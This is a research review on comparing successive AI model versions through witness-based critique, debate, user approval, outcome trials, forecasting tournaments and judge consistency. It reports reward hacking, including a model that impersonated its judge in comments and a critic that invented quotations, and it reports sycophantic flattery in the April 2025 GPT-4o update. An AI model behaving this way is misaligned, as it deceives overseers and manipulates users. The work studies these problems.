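Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, designed a procedure for comparing models on questions that people can no longer grade. It relies on what they call witnesses, pieces of evidence that prove an error and that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A counterexample to one step of a 50-page proof is a witness. The procedure has five steps:

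1. One model writes a question and answers it. The other models look for faults in both, and a single successful objection removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or claims a specific error and supplies a witness. It may also claim that the answer leaves out a step needed to check it.
4. The two models can debate the claim, with up to five turns each.
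5. The remaining models rule on that claim alone. If they all agree, their ruling stands, and otherwise a person decides.

The answer wins if the questioner accepts it or if the claim against it fails. A win shows only that this critic didn't establish an error, so the answer could still be wrong.

A Bradley-Terry model then turns the results into ratings by treating each question as an opponent whose strength is its difficulty. Difficulty has two parts, one for the model that wrote the question and one for the individual question. If a question has a difficulty of 0.8, an answer from a predecessor with a strength of 1.2 survives 60% of the time, and one from a candidate with a strength of 1.5 survives 67% of the time. Both versions are rated on the same scale, although no judge compares their answers side by side.

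Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, each of which wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The first step removed about a quarter of the 2,464 possible pairings of a question with an answering model. The questioners challenged 618 answers, and the model judges unanimously upheld 566 of these challenges. People had to rule on 44 challenges to answers and on 17 other claims. This took about 90 hours, including work on earlier trials.

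The ratings agreed well with scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ratings fitted to some of the questions predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for a forecast based only on how often answers survived overall.

The rankings also barely changed when models as weak as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, but this was an easy test because people had decided so few of the claims. A comparison that used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth supports the method more strongly. By that standard, the eight models answered correctly between 16% and 99% of the time, but as critics they judged correctly between 88% and 96% of the time. Even the weaker models could therefore recognise many errors of the kind they made themselves.

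The researchers looked for missed errors by checking whether surviving answers contradicted one another. About 4% of pairs did, and most of those involved weak models. Among the strongest models the figure was at most 0.4%, but two models that make the same mistake won't contradict each other.

This evidence concerns large differences in ability. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-5.2, released in 2025, and the four strongest had similar ratings. A single bootstrapping step may change a model by less than the differences among those four. Developers would then need many more questions to detect the change, as with any other paired test.

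### What carries over to writing and advice

Suppose a model tells a tenant that she must give two months' notice. A critic can quote the clause in her lease that requires only one, and a judge without legal training can settle the matter. The critic helps the judge much less by objecting that her notice letter is too harsh, or that she should negotiate instead of leaving, because no short passage proves either objection. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method could work for creative writing, ethics or policy analysis.

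Some objections fall between these cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could point out a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal or an inconsistency between two sections of a text. A judge could check either objection more easily than the quality of the whole piece. However, they tested only programming and puzzles.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the closest test with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a development, and another copy argued for a false one. About half of the judges began with a false belief. The judges' overall accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When only one model argued for an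 assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but the judges still got about 40% of the questions wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a procedure that helps human judges may mislead the model that developers use to replace them.

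Even where critics can dispute individual claims, counting successful objections doesn't measure how good the advice is, because one wrong medicine dose matters more than ten wrong dates. A model can also avoid objections by saying little, for example by only suggesting that the user consult a lawyer. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where giving up counts as a loss and a critic can object to a missing step. For advice, someone would have to decide what a complete answer should include, which again requires an overall judgement.

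### Winning by persuading

The main objection to all these methods is that a system may win disputes because it is persuasive rather than right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

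The findings about accuracy matter most for judging. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. AI seems to have won largely by saying more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human debaters' message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

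In these conversations, nobody was present to point out false claims. Defenders of debate reply that an equally able opponent would point them out, and Carro and colleagues' results with human judges give this some support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave this reply a more demanding test by training a model on the judge's verdicts. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model with fixed parameters rewarded the solutions it considered correct.

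Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model acted as a critic, earning rewards for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

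This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won nearly every dispute by writing at length. With a weaker judge, even a word-limited critic invented quotations. They also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side without a critic, as head-to-head acceptance tests do. The model learned to exploit this faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The danger is greatest when developers also train the candidate on the verdicts, because training then rewards whatever sways the judge.

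*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against the reply. Each of 369 people judged one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick such as jargon, faulty logic or extra length. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of judges identified the side using the trick.

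An advantage of this size could defeat an acceptance test, as the judge's bias toward length did in the earlier example. However, the experiment probably overstates how well such tricks work against a real opponent. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not answer the rewritten arguments. They also used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Asking judges to name the evidence they relied on might help, although people who reason well may simply be more likely to cite evidence.

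### Judges and critics from the same chain

The reply to the persuasion objection requires an opponent as able as the system it criticises. In a bootstrapping step, the predecessor is supposed to be weaker than the candidate, so it may miss the candidate's subtler errors. Another copy of the candidate would be as able, but it would probably miss the same errors the candidate does. If the candidate misunderstands how a medicine works and gives mistaken advice about it, the copy is likely to accept that advice.

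Using the predecessor as the judge creates a related problem. Kenton and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which each generation judges the next, as a natural way for AI development to proceed. If the predecessor favours confident answers, a candidate trained on its verdicts may learn to give such answers and to prefer them when it judges the following version. Debate may not stop this preference from being passed on, because both debaters gain by appealing to it.

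Marro and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping the two models in a dispute off the panel and sending split decisions to people. But if every model on the panel makes the same mistake, the ruling is unanimous and no person sees it. Developers could have people check a random sample of unanimous rulings, and could use judges and critics from outside the chain.

Like a fixed test, an outside critic eventually becomes outdated. Later versions of the system then score better partly because the critic misses more of their errors. If developers replace it with a stronger critic, scores may fall even though the answers are no worse. To tell whether a change in scores comes from the critic or the answers, developers can save the previous version's answers and have the new critic judge them alongside the new version's.

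## The view that a step must be tested by its results

Some researchers look at what happens to people after they get advice, because a critic can find a mistake in the advice but can't show that following it would do anyone good. Someone who asks whether to change jobs can tell immediately whether the answer was clear and considerate, but finds out only months later whether the new job suits them. People ask for advice because they want things to turn out well, so a new version of an adviser is better if the people who consult it end up better off than those who consult its predecessor, whatever either group thinks of the answers.

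Ratings would be a good substitute for measuring results if raters could foresee those results. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, coaches, counsellors and others experienced in advising people to judge replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline. The judges didn't know who or what had written each reply. They rated OpenAI's GPT-4o above its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to please people rather than help them, where GPT-5 did slightly better. The newer model may give worse advice, or the judges may have preferred the older one's manner. The judges also ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit, but nobody followed the advice, so the rankings can't show which explanation is right.

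### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a step that passed its tests and then failed in use. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one candidate and evaluated the result. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

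OpenAI then put the candidate through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and chat.
- Internal experts talked to it to see how it behaved, which the company calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for help given to malicious users, and for bad answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the candidate, and OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

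The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the candidate. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at this stage, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

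The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User approval failed as a measure in both training and testing. In training, it rewarded agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In testing, the A/B comparison counted the same kind of thumbs ratings that the model had just learned to get. A candidate trained this way will tend to pass such a test whether or not it helps anyone, however many users take part. The offline evaluations failed because they didn't test for sycophancy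 in enough depth.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings, and that GPT-4o could get high scores from this model too easily. He also wonders whether the update made GPT-4o a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, it was a mixed step that Christiano's ordering does not rank, and a favourable average over all users could have been accurate.

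In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before general release.

None of these changes measures what happens to users after they take the advice. OpenAI caught the problem from early usage, feedback and internal signals, not from evidence that people had been harmed. The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on approval, but weaker evidence for testing results. A sycophancy test or more trust in the expert testers might have been enough.

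### High ratings and unchanged decisions

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people thought of advice and what they did after receiving it. The final sample was 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a human participant, and a third got no advice.

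People rated the quality of the AI's advice 3.72 on average, compared with 2.63 for the human advice. They also found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, because the results are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by up to £10 or raising them by up to £1, compared with no advice.

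There is no correct way to split the money, so the donations measure how much the advice influenced people, not whether it benefited them. But the experiment shows that a large lead in ratings can come with little or no change in behaviour. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans.

Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how it would divide the money. In all 20 attempts, it gave the full £97 to charity. But when it suggested an amount to a person in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Testing a model alone with fixed questions may therefore reveal little about the advice it gives people.

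### Feedback on emails

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. They measured accuracy with general-knowledge questions and with questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In a separate experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to improve their writing.

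| Version | Accuracy on general knowledge | Final accuracy under pressure | Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The approval ratings come from a third group, 200 people who discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version lowest, with averages of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on five-point scales, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline.

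In the writing experiment, each person wrote two emails without help, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. They then asked the AI for feedback at least twice and revised each email themselves, as the AI was not allowed to rewrite it. Another language model graded every draft without being told which version of the AI had given the feedback or whether the draft was a first or final one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the four groups. Their confidence intervals include differences from the baseline of at most about 0.2 points.

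If the baseline were the predecessor and the objective version the candidate, the candidate would fail a test based on satisfaction and tie on a test based on finished emails. This doesn't prove that people prefer feedback that makes their writing worse, because the people who rated the AI were not the ones who wrote the emails. It also doesn't show that the feedback helped, because every group had an AI and people may improve an email simply by going over it again.

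### A case where approval and results agreed

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less conflict between the two. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger or choosing an investment. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with a baseline AI or a more sycophantic one before deciding, or decided without a chat.

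The baseline AI was sycophantic too. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's initial leaning. Its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected such advice to push people further the way they were leaning. The advice also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in the seven tasks with a correct answer. In the other tasks, closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

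With the more sycophantic AI, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the narrowing of choices almost disappeared. Participants rated this version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. A test based on approval would have rejected the version that did less to change people's minds.

Half of the chats in the experiment used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2. Participants clearly preferred GPT-5.2, which led in usefulness by 0.18 points, ten times the standard error. Its effect on decisions depended on its instructions. In the baseline chats, GPT-5.2 seemed to bring choices closer together than GPT-4o did (by 0.24 standard deviations against 0.18), but a difference that large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. With the more sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o still brought choices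 closer together and GPT-5.2 did not, a statistically significant difference.

### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 sessions with it over three weeks, discussing personal matters where easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

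People who used the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful, felt more understood and more strongly intended to act on the advice. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and did not differ in general mood. The difference in satisfaction is modest evidence of harm, because it was small and was not one of the study's main outcomes. It also came from people's ratings, though they were rating their own lives rather than the AI.

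In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If participants' preferences were consistent, it would also have won at least 54.6% of comparisons with the neutral version alone. The people who chose the sycophantic version were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

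These results may not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral version, whereas the baselines in the other two experiments were already quite sycophantic. Approval may rise as an assistant goes from neutral to the usual level of agreeableness, then stop rising. In that case, a test based on approval would rarely reward extra flattery, but a candidate that flatters people less than its predecessor could fail. The tasks also differed, and people may want reassurance about a friendship more than about a tax bill.

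### Forecasts scored by events

Forecasting is the friendliest case for testing by results, because events eventually show how good the advice was. A forecaster states a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and receives a score once the outcome is known. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of

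0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

while a bolder forecast of 90% has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Sounding more certain than the evidence allows therefore makes the score worse, although it might impress a judge.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a team of AI bots competes against a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

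| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores show a large improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026, without anyone having to judge whose reasoning sounded better. But they can't show whether the bots improved again by summer. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change between spring and summer, so if nothing had really changed, chance would still produce a difference at least that large 78% of the time. His p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap implies a standard error of about three points, so the true difference could be about six points in either direction. A single bootstrapping step could easily make too little difference to detect even in a tournament the size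 of spring's, which Metaculus says had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

Scoring forecasts against actual events also lets developers test amplification. In the summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Adding the other bots made the combined forecast worse, which might have been hard to notice from reading their explanations.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, draws a similar conclusion about the best systems from another benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes such claims. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection that tournament questions have to be short-term applies to any test of this kind. Results on such questions are weak evidence of how well a system forecasts the distant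 future.

### Why results are harder to use for advice

Developers can ask two versions of a forecaster the same question and score both answers against the same outcome. They can't do this with advice, because a person who asks whether to change jobs will either change or stay, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Developers have to give the two versions to different people at random and compare the groups. Without paired comparisons, differences between people's lives add a great deal of noise.

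Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial like this with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who received personal advice said they had followed it, but the advice group's well-being was no better than the control group's.

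Some of the chatbots also had information about the person, such as age and answers to questionnaires. This is similar to a bootstrapping step in which the model stays the same but gets more information. The extra information raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 on the researchers' combined scale (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08), so a large trial can detect a small improvement. But even the better-informed version left people no better off than a chat about hobbies. Comparing it only with its predecessor would have missed this, so developers also need a group that gets no advice to find out whether either version is worth consulting.

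The control group also helps prevent false alarms. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. Without the hobby group, developers might have blamed the advice for the decline.

People who ignore advice reduce its average effect. If better advice would raise well-being by 0.10 among those who follow it, and 75% do, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.075. Detecting that takes about 1.8 times as many people as it would if everyone followed the advice. Counting only those who followed it would mislead developers, as Luettgau and colleagues' results show. Followers improved by 0.11 more than non-followers on the same scale, but in the hobby group, those who followed the chatbot's suggestions improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to begin with, or more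 inclined to report that things are going well.

Comparing everyone who received each version avoids this bias and gives a candidate credit for advice that people are more willing to follow. But a more persuasive candidate could then beat one whose advice is sounder, if both do good and more people act on the persuasive one's advice. Developers could reasonably count that as a success. The same persuasiveness is dangerous when the advice is bad, though, and a trial limited to everyday problems may never show that.

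Testing a step by its results can also be slow. AlphaGo Zero's short run produced a candidate about every six minutes. Luettgau and colleagues had to wait two to three weeks for an answer, though that would still have been quick enough to keep up with GPT-4o's major updates, which came about ten weeks apart on average. A trial of pension advice would take decades, and by then developers would have replaced the system many times.

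Simulation can shorten the wait for results. Stanford's business school describes research that simulated people following AI financial advice throughout their lives. Many of the simulated people retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the real people who had written the questions had less than $10,000 in savings. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that such advice would bring people closer to what standard economic models recommend. It also identifies faults in the advice, such as failing to adjust spending properly after a change in income. But a simulation replaces the real result with assumptions about markets, incomes and how closely people follow advice, so a candidate could score well because its advice suits those assumptions.

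Developers could also accept a candidate provisionally and withdraw it if the results are bad, as OpenAI did within days. This is harder in a chain of steps, because by the time the results arrive, developers may have trained several later versions on the faulty one's answers. They would have to withdraw those too, and they couldn't take back advice that people had already acted on.

Checking the judge is a less demanding use of slow results. Developers could take pairs of old versions whose results are already known and see whether the judge picks the version that helped people more. If it does so for many pairs, they have some reason to trust its faster verdicts on new candidates. They have the least reason to trust those verdicts when they have also trained the candidate on the judge's verdicts.

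### What counts as a result in writing

When a text has a practical purpose, its result is easy to name. The complaint about the headphones succeeds if the shop sends the right pair. Naveed and Fain used emails with no real recipients, so they measured revision quality instead, by having a model grade the drafts against a scoring guide. This is closer to a result than writers' opinions of the feedback, because it measures what the feedback did to the text. But the grade is still a judgement of a text, and a grader biased towards length would favour feedback that leads people to write more. In their experiment, users of the objective version added about 15 words per email on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the other versions.

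Developers can test an explanation by checking whether readers understand it. They could give two versions of a medicine leaflet to different readers and ask each reader what to do after missing a dose. The question has a right answer, so nobody has to judge the prose. However, the test covers only the facts needed to answer its questions, so a leaflet could pass with those facts in large type and everything else hard to find. Developers also have to check the answers against medical facts rather than the leaflet, because readers can correctly understand a mistaken instruction.

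Readers' choices are a third kind of result. A charity can send two versions of an appeal to random halves of its mailing list and compare the donations. This measures the charity's success, which isn't the same as the reader's benefit. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI raised more money than professional canvassers, but the donations can't show whether the donors were later glad they gave. A misleading appeal may raise more than an honest one. Similarly, people may finish an article because it is good or because it delays the answer its headline promised.

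A poem, a story or a letter of condolence has few results that developers could count. The nearest thing is the effect on the intended reader, so for a letter of condolence they would have to ask the bereaved person rather than a panel. Expert and ordinary readers may also disagree. An essay on economic policy is even harder to test by its results. Readers can say whether it changed their minds, but whether it changed them for the better depends on whether the essay is right. If nobody adopts the policy, no result will show whether it is, and developers have to go back to judging the argument.

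## Whether wins over successive predecessors add up to progress

When developers can't measure results, they have to rely on judged comparisons, usually only between each version and the one before it. Suppose version 1 beats version 0, version 2 beats version 1, and so on up to version 10. This chain of wins is a sign of steady progress only if preferences are close to transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers version 2 to version 1 and version 1 to version 0 also prefers version 2 to version 0. Otherwise, each version can beat the one before it even though version 10 is no better than version 0.

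### How consistent judges produce a cycle

In a 1785 work on majority voting, the French mathematician Condorcet described how majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three readers compare three versions of an adviser. One cares only about accuracy and ranks them A, C, B. Another cares only about clarity and ranks them B, A, C. The last cares only about warmth and ranks them C, B, A. Each reader is consistent, but two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Developers who followed the majority from A to B to C and back to A would see every new version win 67% of the votes, above AlphaGo Zero's 55% threshold.

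If three readers rank three versions at random, such a Condorcet cycle appears about 5.6% of the time. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, for three or more people whose rankings are partly random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of possible answers grows. They also prove that one score per answer can reproduce the majority's preferences only if there is no cycle. But a cycle somewhere among thousands of possible answers need not affect the few versions in a chain.

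A single judge who weighs several qualities can also have circular preferences. Hamm and Zhang give an example with three versions and three qualities, here called accuracy, clarity and warmth.

| Version | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose version B beats version A on clarity and warmth, C beats B on accuracy and warmth, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. A judge who prefers whichever version is better on more qualities will accept each replacement and be back at A after three steps, even if every quality is measured exactly. All three versions have the same average score, so TAME would reject all three replacements, whatever its anchor.

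A series of wins can even end with a version that is worse than the original on every quality. Suppose each step also makes the new version 0.05 worse on every quality. B then scores 0.25, 0.85 and 0.55, C scores 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and the version after C scores 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15. Each version still beats its predecessor on two of the three qualities, but the last is 0.15 worse than the original on all three.

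A judge who adds up the qualities with fixed weights can't produce a cycle, because each version gets a single total. Cycles require weights that change from one comparison to the next. For example, a judge who decides by whichever quality differs most would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the same cycle in reverse. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a related explanation for cycles in language models. A model's choices may mix several orderings that are each coherent and look inconsistent only when combined.

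### Ten steps in one match

Developers who have saved version 0 can test whether the wins add up. Suppose each of ten versions beats its predecessor 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply:

(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4

Version 10 should therefore beat version 0 about 88% of the time, a lead of about 350 Elo points. Developers can compare the two directly on fresh prompts and see how far the result falls short of 88%.

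| Version 10's win rate against version 0 | What it means |
|---|---|
| About 88% | The wins add up as the Bradley-Terry model predicts |
| Between 55% and 88% | Version 10 is ahead, but by less than the steps imply |
| Between 50% and 55% | Version 10 is ahead by less than a single step |
| Below 50% | The chain contains a cycle |

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, define two kinds of transitivity that help interpret the result. Plain transitivity requires only that the options can be ranked so that none loses on average to a lower one, so it excludes only the last row. Strong transitivity also requires that, if A ranks above B and B above C, A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it excludes the last two rows.

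Testing whether version 10 beats the original takes few comparisons. If its true win rate is 88%, it will win at least nine of eleven comparisons 86% of the time, while a version no better than the original would do so 3% of the time. Detecting that a version beats its immediate predecessor 55% of the time takes about 620 comparisons. Eleven comparisons are too few to measure any shortfall from 88%, but 400 would estimate version 10's win rate to within about three percentage points.

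A shortfall doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic, because selection can inflate the recorded win rates, as it inflated the test scores in Hu and Tang's experiments. If the true win rate was 52% per step, the predicted win rate over ten steps is only 69%. Repeating each step's comparison on fresh prompts removes this inflation but not random error. With 400 comparisons per step, the prediction of 88% has a 95% range of roughly 80% to 93%.

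Progress may also be narrow. Suppose every step improves only the system's poems, which make up 10% of the prompts. The newer version always wins on poems, and the judge splits evenly on everything else. Every version then beats every earlier one 55% of the time, so version 10 beats version 0 by no more than version 1 did. The poems may have improved enormously over those ten steps, but the win rate on them was already 100% after the first. Separate win rates for each kind of prompt would show that only the poems improved.

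Nor does a result of 88% prove competence, because wins that come from a judge's bias toward length can add up just as well.

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, already play this kind of match. For version 15, they tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about 200. They measured Stockfish 16 by playing it directly against version 15, not by adding up such small gains, and reported a lead of up to 50 Elo points, equivalent to a score of 57%.

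*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a short chain of versions of a model that trained on its own judgments of its answers, with no game to win. With GPT-4 as the judge, the second version won 55.5% of comparisons with the first and lost 11.7%, and the third won 47.7% against the second and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties. Counting ties as half a win gives win rates of 72% and 68%, which imply that the third version would have a win rate of 84% against the first. Against a baseline model about as good as the first version, the third won 62.5% of comparisons, so its win rate was at most 81%, which assumes that all the others were ties. The shortfall from 84% is small, and over two steps it could easily be chance.

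Comparing the versions through a common opponent gives a lower figure. The first version beat GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time, and the third beat it 20.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those rates imply that the third would beat the first an estimated 70% of the time. Both methods indicate that the system improved.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles directly. They took three models' answers to the same instructions, had a judge compare every pair in both orders, and counted the instructions on which its verdicts were intransitive. They repeated this with trios of models that were close in quality and trios that were far apart.

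| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, worst clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was hardly better than chance by this measure. The stronger judge was much more consistent, but it contradicted itself most when the models were close, as successive versions in a bootstrapping chain usually are.

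Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, partly caused the cycles. But some cycles remained on instructions where every GPT-4-Turbo verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Asking the judge to reason before deciding reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

The contradictions largely cancelled out over many instructions. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no trio in which model A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A overall, though a few appeared when they showed each pair in only one random order. This supports head-to-head tests, because an acceptance test compares whole versions rather than single answers. But the win rates didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time,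 but it won 72%.

These judges date from 2023 or earlier. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes later research as finding that cycles are common, and more frequent with weaker judges. But a newer judge isn't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) looked at long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5.

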